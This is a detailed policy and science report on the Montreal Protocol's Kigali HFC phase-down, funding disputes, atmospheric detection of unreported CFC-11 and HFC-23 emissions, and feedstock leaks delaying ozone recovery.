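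The ten later countries could also push the world total up again. They have no limit until their freeze starts in 2028, and they have an incentive to consume more until their baseline period closes at the end of 2026. The old HCFC rules for developing countries gave a similar incentive.

Almost all parties have met their first targets. At the November 2025 meeting, the parties asked Mali, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Tajikistan and Zambia for plans to return to compliance, according to EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions* (2025). The first targets were easy for developing countries because their baselines left room for growth. Developed countries have faced a harder target since 2024, and their limit will halve in 2029.

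By October 2026 the Multilateral Fund had approved first-stage HFC plans for 91 developing countries, worth a total of $174.5 million. A UN official told the November meeting that the Fund's investments were already helping to avoid emissions of more than 78 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. That is about 0.1% of the saving expected by 2050, which depends mostly on cuts that are not yet due.

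### The pandemic and the baselines

When the parties chose 2020–2022 as the baseline period for most developing countries, they could not have known that a pandemic would cover nearly all of it. Construction, tourism and trade collapsed in many countries, and refrigerant imports fell with them. A country whose imports were low in those three years would have a permanently lower limit.

Suppose the country in the example would have used 10,000 tonnes of HFC-134a every year, but the pandemic reduced this to 7,000 in 2020 and 8,000 in 2021. Its average for 2020–2022 would fall to 8,333 tonnes, and its baseline would fall from 26.1 to 23.7 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent. That is a 9% reduction, and every later limit would also be 9% lower. A country with no past HCFC use would see a 17% reduction, because its baseline would have no fixed HCFC component to offset the drop.

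At their 2023 meeting in Nairobi, the parties adopted a decision on the pandemic's effects on the baselines of certain countries. They did not make an adjustment, so the general formula and percentages stayed the same, whatever relief those countries received. Raising the affected baselines would loosen the limits, because it would allow more HFCs than the text does. Unlike the methyl bromide exemptions, though, it would bring the limits closer to what the parties had expected when they signed. In 2024 delegates decided against further talks on a related request, for extra funding for countries that the pandemic had hit hard, because the idea "did not have the support of most parties", IISD reported.

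### Calls for a faster schedule

The HFC limits will keep falling for two decades under the 2016 schedules, but the parties have not brought any of the dates forward. By contrast, they tightened the CFC limits twice within five years of signing the treaty. Developing countries' HCFC limits are a closer comparison, and the parties did not change those from 1995 to 2007. Ten years without an HFC adjustment is therefore not unusual, and is weak evidence of what the parties will do in the next ten.

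Some groups want a faster HFC phase-down. In October 2026, Kaur and colleagues called for governments to start thinking about ways to accelerate the transition away from HFCs. EIA had hoped that the amendment's tenth anniversary would prompt much greater steps. In 2025 the parties asked for TEAP's study of how much money the Fund would need to include information on accelerated HFC phase-down scenarios. The request did not commit anyone to a faster schedule, but it would give future negotiators some cost estimates, which the parties had lacked when they accelerated the HCFC phase-out in 2007.

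The anniversary meeting, in Kigali in November 2026, does not appear to have considered moving the HFC dates earlier. An adjustment proposal must reach the parties six months before a meeting, and the Bulletin's account of the July preparatory talks mentions none. The Ozone Secretariat's *Draft decisions for consideration by the Thirty-Eighth Meeting of the Parties* (2026) contains five proposals from governments: one on a destruction technology, two on illegal trade, one on Azerbaijan's HFC schedule and one on the State of Palestine's status. The Secretariat's account of the meeting, at which the parties adopted 22 decisions, also mentions no earlier HFC dates.

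Azerbaijan's proposal would have loosened its limits by moving it to the easier of the two schedules for developed countries. The country's ratification took effect in February 2026. Under the easier schedule, its limit until 2028 would be 65% of its baseline instead of 60%, and the baseline would include 25% of its HCFC figure instead of 15%, which would also raise every later limit. In July, Canada, the United States and the European Union were open to discussing the request but wanted to see the reasons and data. Canada also pointed out that countries had chosen their own group in 2016, with no objective criteria. The lack of criteria makes it harder to explain why Azerbaijan should be refused and to say who else could ask.

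Much of the talk of acceleration in Kigali was about carrying out the existing schedule. The Friends of the Kigali Amendment, a group that Rwanda leads and relaunched in September 2026, met during the conference. Its priorities were universal ratification, faster implementation, more money and leadership from industry, according to RNA News' *Global partners push to accelerate Kigali Amendment implementation to limit warming* (2026). Rwanda's environment minister called for "a decade of delivery". Faster implementation could bring HFC use below the limits, which would make an earlier schedule easier to agree on, as low use did with CFCs. Until then, a country that had cut its use further than required could still return to its full allowance.

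The treaty looks no closer to covering another gas. In July Lesotho asked for a scientific and technical assessment of nitrous oxide, which it described as the last ozone-depleting substance outside the treaty's controls. Bahrain, supported by Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait and others, objected that countries already had enough to do, that farming depends on the gas and that other conventions were better suited to dealing with it. Lesotho withdrew its proposal so that it could consult other African countries. The objections closely resemble the early objections to controlling HFCs, which took seven years to overcome.

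### United States policy

Congress passed an HFC phase-down, the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, in December 2020, nearly two years before the United States ratified the amendment. The act uses the same percentages and dates as the treaty for every step from 2024. It also lets EPA restrict HFCs in particular products. For example, a 2023 rule required manufacturers of new home air conditioners, starting in 2025, to use refrigerants with a GWP of 700 or less, which ruled out R-410A.

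In autumn 2025 EPA proposed to relax parts of the 2023 rule. Under the proposal, supermarkets could install new systems with a GWP of up to 1,400 until 2032, whereas the 2023 rule required 300 or less from 2027. Contractors could also keep installing air conditioners made before 2025, with no deadline.

Neither change would affect the national cap, which is in the statute. If supermarkets buy more high-GWP refrigerant, the price rises and other users have to buy less. But a system installed in 2030 will probably still need refilling in the 2040s, when the country's limit will be 15%. Relaxing the product rules now would leave more equipment owners competing for a much smaller supply, which would give them a strong reason to lobby for a higher cap. The United States was still a party to the amendment in October 2026.

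### The 2026 Fund settlement

The parties spent more of the Kigali meeting on money than on the limits. They had to decide how much the Multilateral Fund could spend in 2027–2029. In those years, developing countries must finish phasing out HCFCs, apart from the servicing allowance, and make or prepare for their first HFC cuts. TEAP's first estimate, in May 2026, was $1.282–1.755 billion. It later revised this to $1.230–1.692 billion, according to allAfrica.

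The parties agreed on $695 million, of which $360 million is new money and $335 million is left over from earlier contributions. The total covers 41–57% of the estimated need, and the new money alone covers 21–29%.

New money has fallen by roughly a quarter from each of the two previous periods. For 2021–2023 the parties agreed on $540 million, including $475 million in new contributions, according to IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks* (2022). For 2024–2026 they agreed on a record $965 million, about half of it carried over.

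Donors had reasons to distrust the estimate. TEAP had calculated the required cuts from countries' baselines, which are often higher than their actual consumption. A country already below its limit needs less help to meet the next one. TEAP had also assumed that all 19 developing countries outside the amendment would join, which it conceded was optimistic. The United States had argued in 2025 that the last budget was too high and that the Fund was unlikely to approve much more than half of it. The $335 million left over partly supports that view.

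Developing countries replied that the estimate was incomplete. Small countries have to train technicians and run a licensing system however little refrigerant they use, so their cost per tonne is high. TEAP confirmed that its figures for them mainly covered training and fixed costs and left little for anything else. Unspent money can also mean that projects are late. The Fund may then have to pay for them in 2030–2032, when TEAP already expects it to need $1.1–1.3 billion.

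The gap between the settlement and the estimate thus does not measure how far countries will fall short. TEAP told delegates that the costs could be spread somewhat flexibly over the three periods to 2035. If countries run out of money, they will have some legal protection, because the Kigali Amendment extended the 1990 clause on inadequate funding to HFCs.

The settlement also makes an earlier schedule harder to negotiate. In 2007 developing countries accepted faster HCFC cuts together with a promise of "stable and sufficient" funding. Donors who want earlier HFC cuts would have to make a similar promise, and developing countries would judge it partly by what they received in 2026.

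## Unreported CFC-11 and HFC-23: what happened when limits were exceeded

The secretariat checks compliance with the treaty's limits using each government's own report of how much of a chemical its companies made, imported and exported. If a company hides its output from its government, the report is wrong and nobody can tell from the paperwork. But scientists can measure any gas that escapes into the air, and they have found two large discrepancies this way. Emissions of CFC-11, which no country was supposed to be making after 2010, rose after 2012 and fell back by 2019. Emissions of HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that chemical plants make as a byproduct, have been far above the reported amounts since 2015.

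### From air samples to emissions

The amount of a gas in the atmosphere grows by what people emit and shrinks by what natural processes destroy. Rearranged, this gives

emissions = yearly change in the total + yearly loss.

Stations in remote places measure a gas's concentration, usually in parts per trillion (ppt). The yearly loss follows from the gas's lifetime. If a gas lasts 222 years on average, about 1/222 of it disappears each year.

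That is the lifetime of HFC-23, according to IISD. Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Decision XXXVI/3*, a report for the treaty's science panel, give its average concentration in 2023 as 36.8 ppt, up 0.97 ppt from the year before. One part per trillion of HFC-23 throughout the atmosphere weighs about 12,400 tonnes, so the total was about 456,000 tonnes. Then:

growth: 0.97 × 12,400 ≈ 12,000 tonnes

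loss: 456,000 / 222 ≈ 2,100 tonnes

emissions: 12,000 + 2,100 ≈ 14,100 tonnes.

The panel uses a model that divides the atmosphere into twelve boxes and tracks how air mixes between them. The resulting estimate is 14,200 tonnes, give or take 700.

The HFC-23 estimate barely depends on the gas's assumed atmospheric lifetime. If the true lifetime were 200 years, emissions would be only about 200 tonnes higher. CFC-11 emissions are harder to estimate because the gas lasts only about 50 years and its concentration has been falling since the 1990s. Natural processes remove roughly 110,000 tonnes of it a year. If the total in the air falls by 50,000 tonnes in a year, people must have emitted about 60,000. A 10% error in the natural loss would change the emissions estimate by 11,000 tonnes, or nearly a fifth.

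A fixed error of this kind shifts every year's estimate by a similar amount, so it can't create a sudden rise. But a temporary change in the winds that carry CFC-11 up to the stratosphere, where sunlight destroys it, could look like a sudden rise in emissions.

Scientists have some independent checks. Most industry is in the Northern Hemisphere, and air takes roughly a year to mix across the equator, so higher emissions widen the difference in concentration between north and south. For HFC-23, that difference shrank from 1.40 ppt in 2019 to 1.13 ppt in 2023, while estimated emissions also fell. A Canadian satellite has measured almost the same growth in atmospheric HFC-23 as the ground stations.

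To find out where a gas comes from, researchers need stations close to the sources, where concentrations jump when the wind blows from an emitting area. They use weather models to trace the air backwards, then work out which pattern of emissions would best reproduce the jumps. Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, is the most important station in both cases because it often receives air from eastern China.

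The treaty limits production, but atmospheric measurements detect emissions. CFC-11 in insulating foam may take decades to leak out, so scientists who detect extra emissions still have to show that the gas is newly made.

### CFC-11: a banned chemical returns

Countries had reported almost no CFC-11 production since 2006. Old foam in buildings and refrigerators still leaked the gas, but emissions should have declined slowly as less of it remained in the foam.

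In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues published *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*. Their measurements from remote stations showed that the concentration of CFC-11 fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, then fell only about half as fast. A simple model implied that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000, or about a quarter. More detailed simulations suggested that changes in the stratosphere could account for up to half of that apparent rise.

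Other evidence was harder to explain. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres had grown by 50%. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall with other industrial gases, which suggested an active source upwind. The researchers thought old foam was unlikely to have started leaking so much faster, and concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

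EIA exposed illegal production in China that summer. Its investigators reported that 18 foam companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. These admissions were evidence that air samples could not have provided, but they were not enough to work out how much CFC-11 the industry was using.

A year later, Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and their colleagues estimated CFC-11 emissions from eastern China in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019). They ran frequent measurements from Gosan and Hateruma, a small Japanese island, through several models. Emissions had averaged about 6,400 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 and 13,400 in 2014–2017. The increase of 7,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 3,000, came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

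The increase in emissions from eastern China explained at least 40–60% of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions. Researchers found no significant increase in the other regions they could observe, but large parts of the world had no suitable monitoring station. The rest of the rise could have come from elsewhere in China or from another country.

China had begun inspecting its foam industry in 2018. Officials visited more than a thousand companies, caught about ten using CFC-11, and closed two illegal production sites that held roughly 30 tonnes of it. Those 30 tonnes were less than half a percent of the yearly increase that Rigby and his colleagues estimated for eastern China. Either the inspectors missed most of the production or much of it had already stopped. China also tightened its supervision of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11.

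In Quito in November 2018, the other parties asked the expert panels to investigate and asked all governments to share what they knew and enforce the ban. They avoided opening a formal non-compliance case against China.

Two papers in February 2021 reported that the extra emissions had gone. Montzka's group found that world emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes (±6,000) between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to the 2008–2012 average. Park's group used the Korean and Japanese stations to estimate eastern China's 2019 emissions at 5,000 tonnes (±1,000), about 10,000 tonnes below the 2014–2017 level and somewhat below the level before the rise.

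CFC-11 production may have started to decline before anyone published evidence of it. CFC-11 emissions fell within about a year of the 2018 paper, but Park's group found that emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12, which escape when a factory makes CFC-11, had dropped in eastern China one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did. Publicity and inspections probably helped to end the production and made it riskier to restart, but they may not have been the only cause of the decline.

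Ending production did not undo the damage either. Montzka's group estimated that the CFC-11 stored in foam and equipment had grown by 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes by the start of 2020, and much of that will leak out over the coming decades. The wide range reflects the limits of air measurements, which detect CFC-11 that has escaped but reveal much less about CFC-11 that has been made and not yet released.

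### HFC-23: a by-product that companies are supposed to destroy

HFC-23 forms in small amounts when factories make HCFC-22. Very few people buy it, and nobody smuggles it. In 2023 countries reported making about 1.18 million tonnes of HCFC-22 and generating 24,376 tonnes of HFC-23, about 2% as much. Most HCFC-22 now goes into making other chemicals, a use that the treaty exempts from its limits, so HCFC-22 plants will keep running after the HCFC phase-out.

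HFC-23 has a GWP of 14,800, the highest of any HFC, so 10,000 tonnes are equivalent to 148 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Under the Kigali Amendment, countries must destroy HFC-23 from these plants "to the extent practicable", starting in 2020 or when they ratify. They must report their emissions each year, but reporting how much HFC-23 their plants generate is optional.

From 1995 to 2014, estimates of HFC-23 emissions based on air measurements differed from those based on countries' reports by an average of only 700 tonnes a year. The estimates diverged in 2015. Countries reported destroying more and more HFC-23, but measured emissions rose to about 17,000 tonnes a year in 2018 and 2019.

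The Kyoto Protocol's subsidy for destroying HFC-23 ended in 2015. Without it, a factory that faced no effective inspection would save money by venting the gas. TEAP told the parties that any link was speculative, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). The timing fits, but there is no direct evidence from the factories.

Montzka and colleagues compare measured emissions in 2023 with everything that could account for them:

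| HFC-23 in 2023 | Tonnes |
| --- | --- |
| Emissions estimated from the air | 14,200 ± 700 |
| Emissions from all known sources | 1,600–3,700 |
| Formation in the air from other gases | less than 220 |
| Unexplained emissions | 9,600–13,300 |

The lower end of the unexplained range is the low estimate from air measurements minus the most that other sources could have contributed: 13,500 − 3,700 − 220 ≈ 9,600. The upper end is the high estimate minus the least they could have contributed. A second figure in their report, 11,400–12,800 tonnes, is the gap between measured emissions and those that countries had reported or the scientists could estimate from their data. It does not account for some industrial sources, such as the manufacture of non-stick plastics.

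The scientists estimate from the Gosan measurements that eastern China emitted 5,600 tonnes, plus or minus 700, down from a peak of about 8,000 tonnes in 2019. China reported 900 tonnes for the whole country. The difference of 4,700 tonnes is 30–50% of the global gap.

The regional estimates add up to only 6,100 tonnes, which leaves about 8,100 tonnes of unknown origin. Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia and the United States have no recent estimates based on atmospheric measurements, but they generated only 7% of the reported HFC-23, or around 1,700 tonnes. Even if they had released all of it, more than 6,000 tonnes would still be unexplained. That gas must come from parts of China or other countries that the stations do not cover, from plants that generate more than they report, or from an unidentified source.

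The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's (TEAP) *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) reviews possible sources, including plastics manufacturing, the use of HFC-23 as a raw material, traces of it in other products and several smaller ones. Together they emit perhaps 500–2,500 tonnes a year. The panel found no significant source that had started since 2015 and no change in industry large enough to explain the gap.

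According to the panel's newer figures, measured HFC-23 emissions were again about 14,000 tonnes in 2024, while countries reported 1,003 tonnes from HCFC and HFC plants. China accounted for 938 tonnes of that from 23 facilities, the United States reported 57 tonnes from ten facilities, and India reported zero. The panel could not fully explain why the average plant emits so much more in some countries than in others. It questioned whether the reports cover every source and was not confident that all countries use the same method.

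Countries said that in 2023 they either destroyed about 23,000 tonnes of HFC-23 or used it to make other chemicals. If the plants generated as much as they reported and were responsible for the whole gap between reported and measured emissions, more than 40% of that gas escaped. Ben Adam, a chemist at the University of Bristol who led a separate study of the emissions, told Inside Climate News for *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* that countries were not destroying the gas "even though they should and have the means to". That is the most natural reading of the evidence, but air measurements cannot show whether a plant switched off its incinerator or never reported the gas.

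### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

The parties have asked the panels for more work on HFC-23 at every annual meeting since 2023. According to EIA, the subject took up more negotiating time than any other at the November 2025 meeting in Nairobi.

One delegation wanted the panels to provide more detail about the discrepancy in "Eastern China". Others thought a decision should not single out a region, and the final text does not mention Eastern China. A proposal to press the Multilateral Fund for money to help developing countries cut HFC-23 emissions also failed. The parties asked the panels for another analysis, though some delegates questioned the point of requesting the same report again. The parties also invited countries with HCFC-22 plants to explain voluntarily how they estimate their emissions and to examine their own sources "as appropriate".

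China told the meeting that it was working with academics and foreign researchers to find the source, and asked what more it could do. It also asked why other countries were not investigating their own emissions and why the United States was late publishing its data.

The first complaint had some merit. Atmospheric measurements suggest that north-western Europe emitted about 150 tonnes in 2023, compared with roughly 20 in its latest reports. Relative to reported emissions, Europe's discrepancy was at least as large as China's. But it made up only about 1% of the global gap, so fully correcting the European figures would hardly narrow that gap. The American figures have since appeared, but there are no recent regional measurements to check them against.

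In September 2026 Xu Bijiu, a Chinese vice-minister of the environment, said that China had destroyed 17,000 tonnes of HFC-23 a year for five years (张, 2026, *La Chine dépasse ses objectifs de réduction des gaz à effet de serre*). That is hard to reconcile with the measurements. China generated 19,200 tonnes in 2023, so destroying 17,000 would have left at most 2,200 tonnes to escape, but the scientists detected 5,600 tonnes from eastern China alone. The official figures for generation and destruction could both be right only if eastern China has another large source.

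Two months later in Kigali, the parties again chose a voluntary approach. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they encouraged countries to share emissions estimates based on air measurements and asked the science panel for more analysis. The decision does not require any country to open its plants to inspectors.

### Why the HFC-23 case has lasted longer

Delegates in Nairobi noted that the CFC-11 case had ended much sooner than the HFC-23 dispute. The main difference is probably the rules. Making CFC-11 was illegal everywhere, apart from a few exemptions, so a single unlicensed tank was evidence of an offence. An HCFC-22 plant operates legally, and its owner can argue about how much of the HFC-23 by-product can practicably be destroyed. A country that releases some HFC-23 has not clearly broken its obligation unless it reported a false figure or could practicably have destroyed the gas.

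Investigators also had more sources of information in the CFC-11 case, because illegal producers had to find customers, and those customers talked to investigators. A plant that vents HFC-23 needs no buyer for it, so outsiders would have to inspect the plant's incinerator or measure the air nearby, and the government controls access to the site.

In the CFC-11 case, the Chinese government could blame small illegal businesses and close them without contradicting its own reports much. The HFC-23 discrepancy casts doubt on figures that the government collects from large, licensed plants and sends to the treaty secretariat. To accept the scientists' estimate, it would have to admit that its supervision had failed or that its reports were wrong.

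Persistent scrutiny may still have had some effect. World emissions of HFC-23 fell by about 16% from their 2018–2019 peak to 2023, even though reported HCFC-22 production grew by 15% between 2019 and 2023. Unless the drop came from an unknown source, plants must have been releasing less HFC-23 per tonne of HCFC-22. But emissions have been flat since 2022, and some delegates in Nairobi feared that the dispute could seriously damage trust between the parties if it continued.

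### Gaps in the monitoring network

Scientists could trace half of the CFC-11 rise to two Chinese provinces largely because there were good monitoring stations on nearby islands. Such stations were set up for research, not to check compliance with the treaty, so their coverage depends on where research has been funded. North-western Europe, East Asia and parts of Australia are well covered. There are no comparable recent estimates of HFC-23 emissions from India or the United States.

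Uneven monitoring affects fairness as well as accuracy. China faces hard questions about HFC-23 partly because it is the largest producer and partly because South Korea happens to have a monitoring station downwind. A country with no station downwind can report zero emissions, as India does, and nobody outside can confirm or challenge the figure.

By 2025 an advisory committee had identified ten possible sites for new monitoring stations, in the five regions with the largest gaps in coverage. The parties agreed to continue studying the sites and set aside $100,000 for 2026. This money covered preparations but would not put any station into operation. The parties also asked the Multilateral Fund's executive committee to consider the cost of monitoring when it drew up rules for funding pilot projects.

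Better coverage would also help with other chemicals. At a meeting in July 2026, the treaty's fire suppression experts told the British delegation that more accurate regional monitoring would let them pinpoint where halons were escaping, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The secretariat warned at the same meeting that, without changes, its cash reserves would fall below the required level by 2031.

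In Kigali that November, the parties all acknowledged that monitoring mattered, but they could not agree on the next step and adopted no decision. They discussed who would govern and pay for the stations, who could see the data and who would be liable if something went wrong, but left matters such as the operating arrangements for host countries unsettled. Liability and data are awkward subjects because a station can expose its host, or the host's neighbours, to accusations. Bangladesh, however, told the parties in 2025 that it was proud of its station on Bhola Island.

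A separate network of stations tracks whether the ozone layer is recovering, but it cannot identify who is emitting HFC-23. In September 2026 the World Meteorological Organization warned that this network was shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

The parties have also made little progress on licensing, reporting and illegal trade. EIA has campaigned for stronger action on all three since it exposed the CFC-11 production. The parties discussed them in 2025 and 2026 but failed to agree on a decision either time, even though some of the tools discussed in 2026 were voluntary.

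### North Korea's suspension from HCFC trade

At the same Nairobi meeting where the parties argued over whether to mention eastern China, they suspended North Korea's right to trade HCFCs with all other parties, without real debate. North Korea had repeatedly produced and consumed more HCFCs than it had committed to. The suspension lasts until North Korea returns to compliance or the parties decide otherwise. It was the first time they had suspended a country's trading rights.

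They had warned North Korea at three earlier meetings. The Implementation Committee, which reviews breaches, then recommended the suspension, and the full meeting adopted it. North Korea had sent no delegation. One delegate called the decision a "clear escalation" from the treaty's usual collaborative approach, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

The sanction may not reduce North Korea's use of HCFCs by much. The country makes its own, so a trade ban can stop it from importing more or exporting a surplus, but not from producing for its own market. The sanction may be more useful for showing other countries that warnings can have consequences.

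North Korea was also an easy case. The committee could compare its HCFC production and consumption with numerical limits. HFC-23 has no such limit, and the strongest evidence of excess emissions comes from scientists' estimates for part of a country. North Korea was easier politically too, because few companies depend on HCFC trade with it, while China was by far the largest producer of HCFC-22 in the last years for which public figures exist. The suspension shows that the parties will act on a clear and repeated breach by an isolated country, but they have not yet faced the same choice over a major producer.

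## Feedstocks: an exemption that new evidence has not closed

The treaty's exemption for HCFC-22 used to make other chemicals is part of a broader exemption for feedstocks, which are chemicals that a factory uses up in making others. Countries may produce unlimited amounts of controlled substances for this purpose, including the CFCs and carbon tetrachloride that they have otherwise almost entirely stopped making. The parties allowed this because they expected that very little feedstock would leak and that its use would decline. Both expectations now look wrong, but the parties have not changed the exemption.

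### Why the treaty leaves feedstock out

The exemption is part of the treaty's definition of production, which subtracts any amount "entirely used" as feedstock. The treaty calculates a country's consumption from its production, so feedstock counts towards neither limit. Governments must still report each year how much of it they produce and use.

The parties wrote this exemption into the treaty in London in 1990, in the same amendment that first limited carbon tetrachloride, then a major feedstock for CFC-11 and CFC-12. Molecules converted into another chemical cannot reach the stratosphere, so only leaks mattered. Companies had a reason to prevent leaks because they would be "leaking their profits", as the atmospheric scientist Luke Western told Winn for *A regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery by years* (2026).

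The London meeting also urged governments to minimise the leaks. In 1994, four years after the exemption, the technology panel, TEAP, estimated that well-designed and well-managed plants emitted about 0.5% of what they produced. Because that figure described good plants, it was always an optimistic estimate for the whole world. TEAP also projected that total feedstock emissions would fall by 2000, as the CFC phase-out removed much of the demand for carbon tetrachloride.

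### How use and leakage changed

Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) test both assumptions against later data in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*. Reported feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. Much of it now goes into products that factories made in much smaller quantities, or not at all, in the treaty's early years. The table shows the growth rates the researchers assume for five of the main feedstocks.

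| Feedstock | ODP | Growing uses | Yearly growth, 2025–2034 | Yearly growth, 2035–2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carbon tetrachloride | 1.1 | substitutes for HFCs | 4% | none |
| CFC-113 and CFC-113a | 0.8 | plastics and other chemicals | 2% | none |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | non-stick plastics | 4% | 4% |
| HCFC-142b | 0.065 | a plastic used in electric car batteries | 6% | 4% |
| Halon-1301 | 10 | insecticides and medicines | 4% | 4% |

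The Kigali Amendment is partly responsible for the growth in carbon tetrachloride use. As the HFC limits fall, manufacturers switch to hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), which break down quickly in the air and are outside the treaty. Factories make several HFOs from carbon tetrachloride, which is much worse for ozone than HFCs are. Its exempt use as a feedstock grew by 4–5% a year from 2014 to 2024.

Air measurements gave the first sign of higher leakage, showing that the world still emitted tens of thousands of tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year after 2010, when countries were supposed to have ended all non-feedstock uses. A leak rate of 0.5% could not account for that, even after researchers added the carbon tetrachloride that forms during PVC production and the amount escaping from landfills and other old sites. They raised the estimated leak rate to 4.3%, with 2% escaping during production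 and 2.3% during use.

For the other feedstocks, scientists divided the emissions they inferred from the atmosphere by the production that countries reported, which gave 2–4%. TEAP reached a similar figure in 2024 by adding up the stages of the process: 2.5% from production, 0.5% from distribution and 0.6% from conversion into the final product, or 3.6% in all. For every 1,000 tonnes of feedstock produced, the two assumptions give

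1,000 × 0.5% = 5 tonnes emitted,

1,000 × 3.6% = 36 tonnes emitted.

Growth in use multiplies the difference. An industry that used 1,000 tonnes in 2000 and grew at the average rate would have used 2,630 tonnes in 2024 and emitted about 95 tonnes. That is 19 times the original 5 tonnes, whereas the parties had expected emissions to decline.

The damage depends heavily on the chemical. If 36 tonnes escape from the production of 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22, that is 2 ODP-tonnes. Producing 1,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, which has a higher leak rate, releases 43 tonnes, or 47 ODP-tonnes.

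### The state of the ozone layer and the projected delay

The ozone layer is recovering slowly. Ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The hole's size varies a lot from year to year. After a small hole in 2025, the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, reaching 10.5 million square miles (27 million square kilometres) on 18 September, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). NOAA (2026) attributed the greater ozone loss to weather and said the long-term recovery was still on track.

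In its 2022 assessment, its latest published in full, the science panel expected that if current policies stayed in place, ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The panel has since issued the executive summary of its 2026 assessment, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

Reimann and colleagues instead define recovery as the point when chlorine and bromine in the mid-latitude stratosphere return to their 1980 level. Ozone outside the polar regions can recover sooner, partly because greenhouse gases cool the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone. The recovery dates in their paper are therefore not comparable with the 2040 date for ozone itself.

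The researchers projected emissions to 2100 under three scenarios that differ only in the leak rate from 2024 onwards. All three use the same forecast of feedstock production, which levels off by 2050, and the same emissions from old equipment and other sources. Weighted by ODP, total emissions in 2024 were about 90,000 tonnes.

| Scenario | Share of feedstock that leaks | Total emissions in 2050, weighted by ODP | Chlorine and bromine back at 1980 level |
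| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business as usual | 3.6% (4.3% for carbon tetrachloride) | 63,000 tonnes | 2073 |
| Low | 0.5% | 30,000 tonnes | 2066 |
| Zero | none | 15,000 tonnes | 2065 |

Continued leakage would delay ozone recovery by seven years compared with leakage at the rate assumed in the 1990s. The estimate ranges from 6 to 11 years, mainly because future production is uncertain. Carbon tetrachloride contributes most to the delay. Cutting leakage to 0.5% at every plant would speed recovery by seven years, and eliminating the remaining leaks would add only one more. Controlling leaks could therefore help the ozone layer nearly as much as ending feedstock use altogether.

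Some of the researchers' assumptions lower the estimate. They assume that carbon tetrachloride use stops growing after 2034. If all feedstock production kept growing until 2050 at the rate of the past decade, the delay would be well over ten years. They also apply the 3.6% leak rate to halon-1301. TEAP has discussed a figure of 26%, but the researchers do not consider the evidence for it conclusive. At 26%, recovery would take four years longer, and a plant producing 1,000 tonnes of halon-1301 a year would emit 2,600 ODP-tonnes a year, compared with 360 at the lower rate.

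The leaks also warm the climate. In 2050 the gap between business as usual and the low scenario would be equivalent to around 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 0.8% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 2024.

### The industry's reply

Fluorocarbon producers replied in June 2026. *Emissions of ozone depleting substances used as feedstocks* points out that feedstock use measured in ODP-tonnes was highest in 1993, fell to a minimum in 1998 and then rose to a lower peak in 2022. Most of the added tonnage was in weaker ozone depleters such as HCFC-22. This is a fair objection to the 163% figure, which also starts close to the 1998 minimum. It does not affect the seven-year delay, because the researchers calculated the delay separately for each chemical.

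The reply also questions the leak rates. Part of the evidence for the 2–4% range came from methyl chloroform. Industry no longer uses it as a solvent, so scientists had treated its remaining emissions as feedstock losses. A 2025 study found that the ocean now releases about 500 tonnes of it a year, up to 30% of the emissions inferred from air measurements, so the leak rate for methyl chloroform may be too high. But the 3.6% rate comes from TEAP's separate estimate of losses at each stage. The reply notes that 3.6% is the middle of a range from 1.5% to 6.1%, and even 1.5% is three times the original assumption.

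European plants report much lower losses, at 0.03% of the feedstock they used in 2024. If that is accurate, the 0.5% target is easily achievable. But companies reported this figure themselves, and air measurements have found more HFC-23 over north-western Europe than countries there reported. The European Union also accounts for less than 5% of the world's feedstock production and use, as the reply acknowledges, so its low losses hardly change the global average.

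### The talks of 2025 and 2026

In 2024 the parties adopted a decision on minimising feedstock emissions, and in November 2025 they considered another in Nairobi. The draft asked TEAP for more analysis and invited governments to supply information, but it would not have set any limits. A negotiating group discussed it on four consecutive days, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

Some delegations objected to the work of collecting more emissions data. One asked what the proposal was for, given that the treaty exempts feedstock. The proponents answered that countries would provide the information voluntarily and that emissions appeared to be much higher than anyone had assumed. The parties had been urging governments to minimise these emissions since 1990, so they had long treated leaks as a concern despite the exemption.

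Other delegations said that some of the emissions belonged under the UN climate convention. That applies to HFCs, some of which are also feedstocks, but the convention leaves CFCs, HCFCs and carbon tetrachloride to the Montreal Protocol. Several delegates also objected to assuming that feedstocks had caused the rise in emissions. This objection was stronger, since about 21,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride emissions in 2022 came from old sites or had no known source. But that uncertainty is a reason to collect more data, as the draft proposed.

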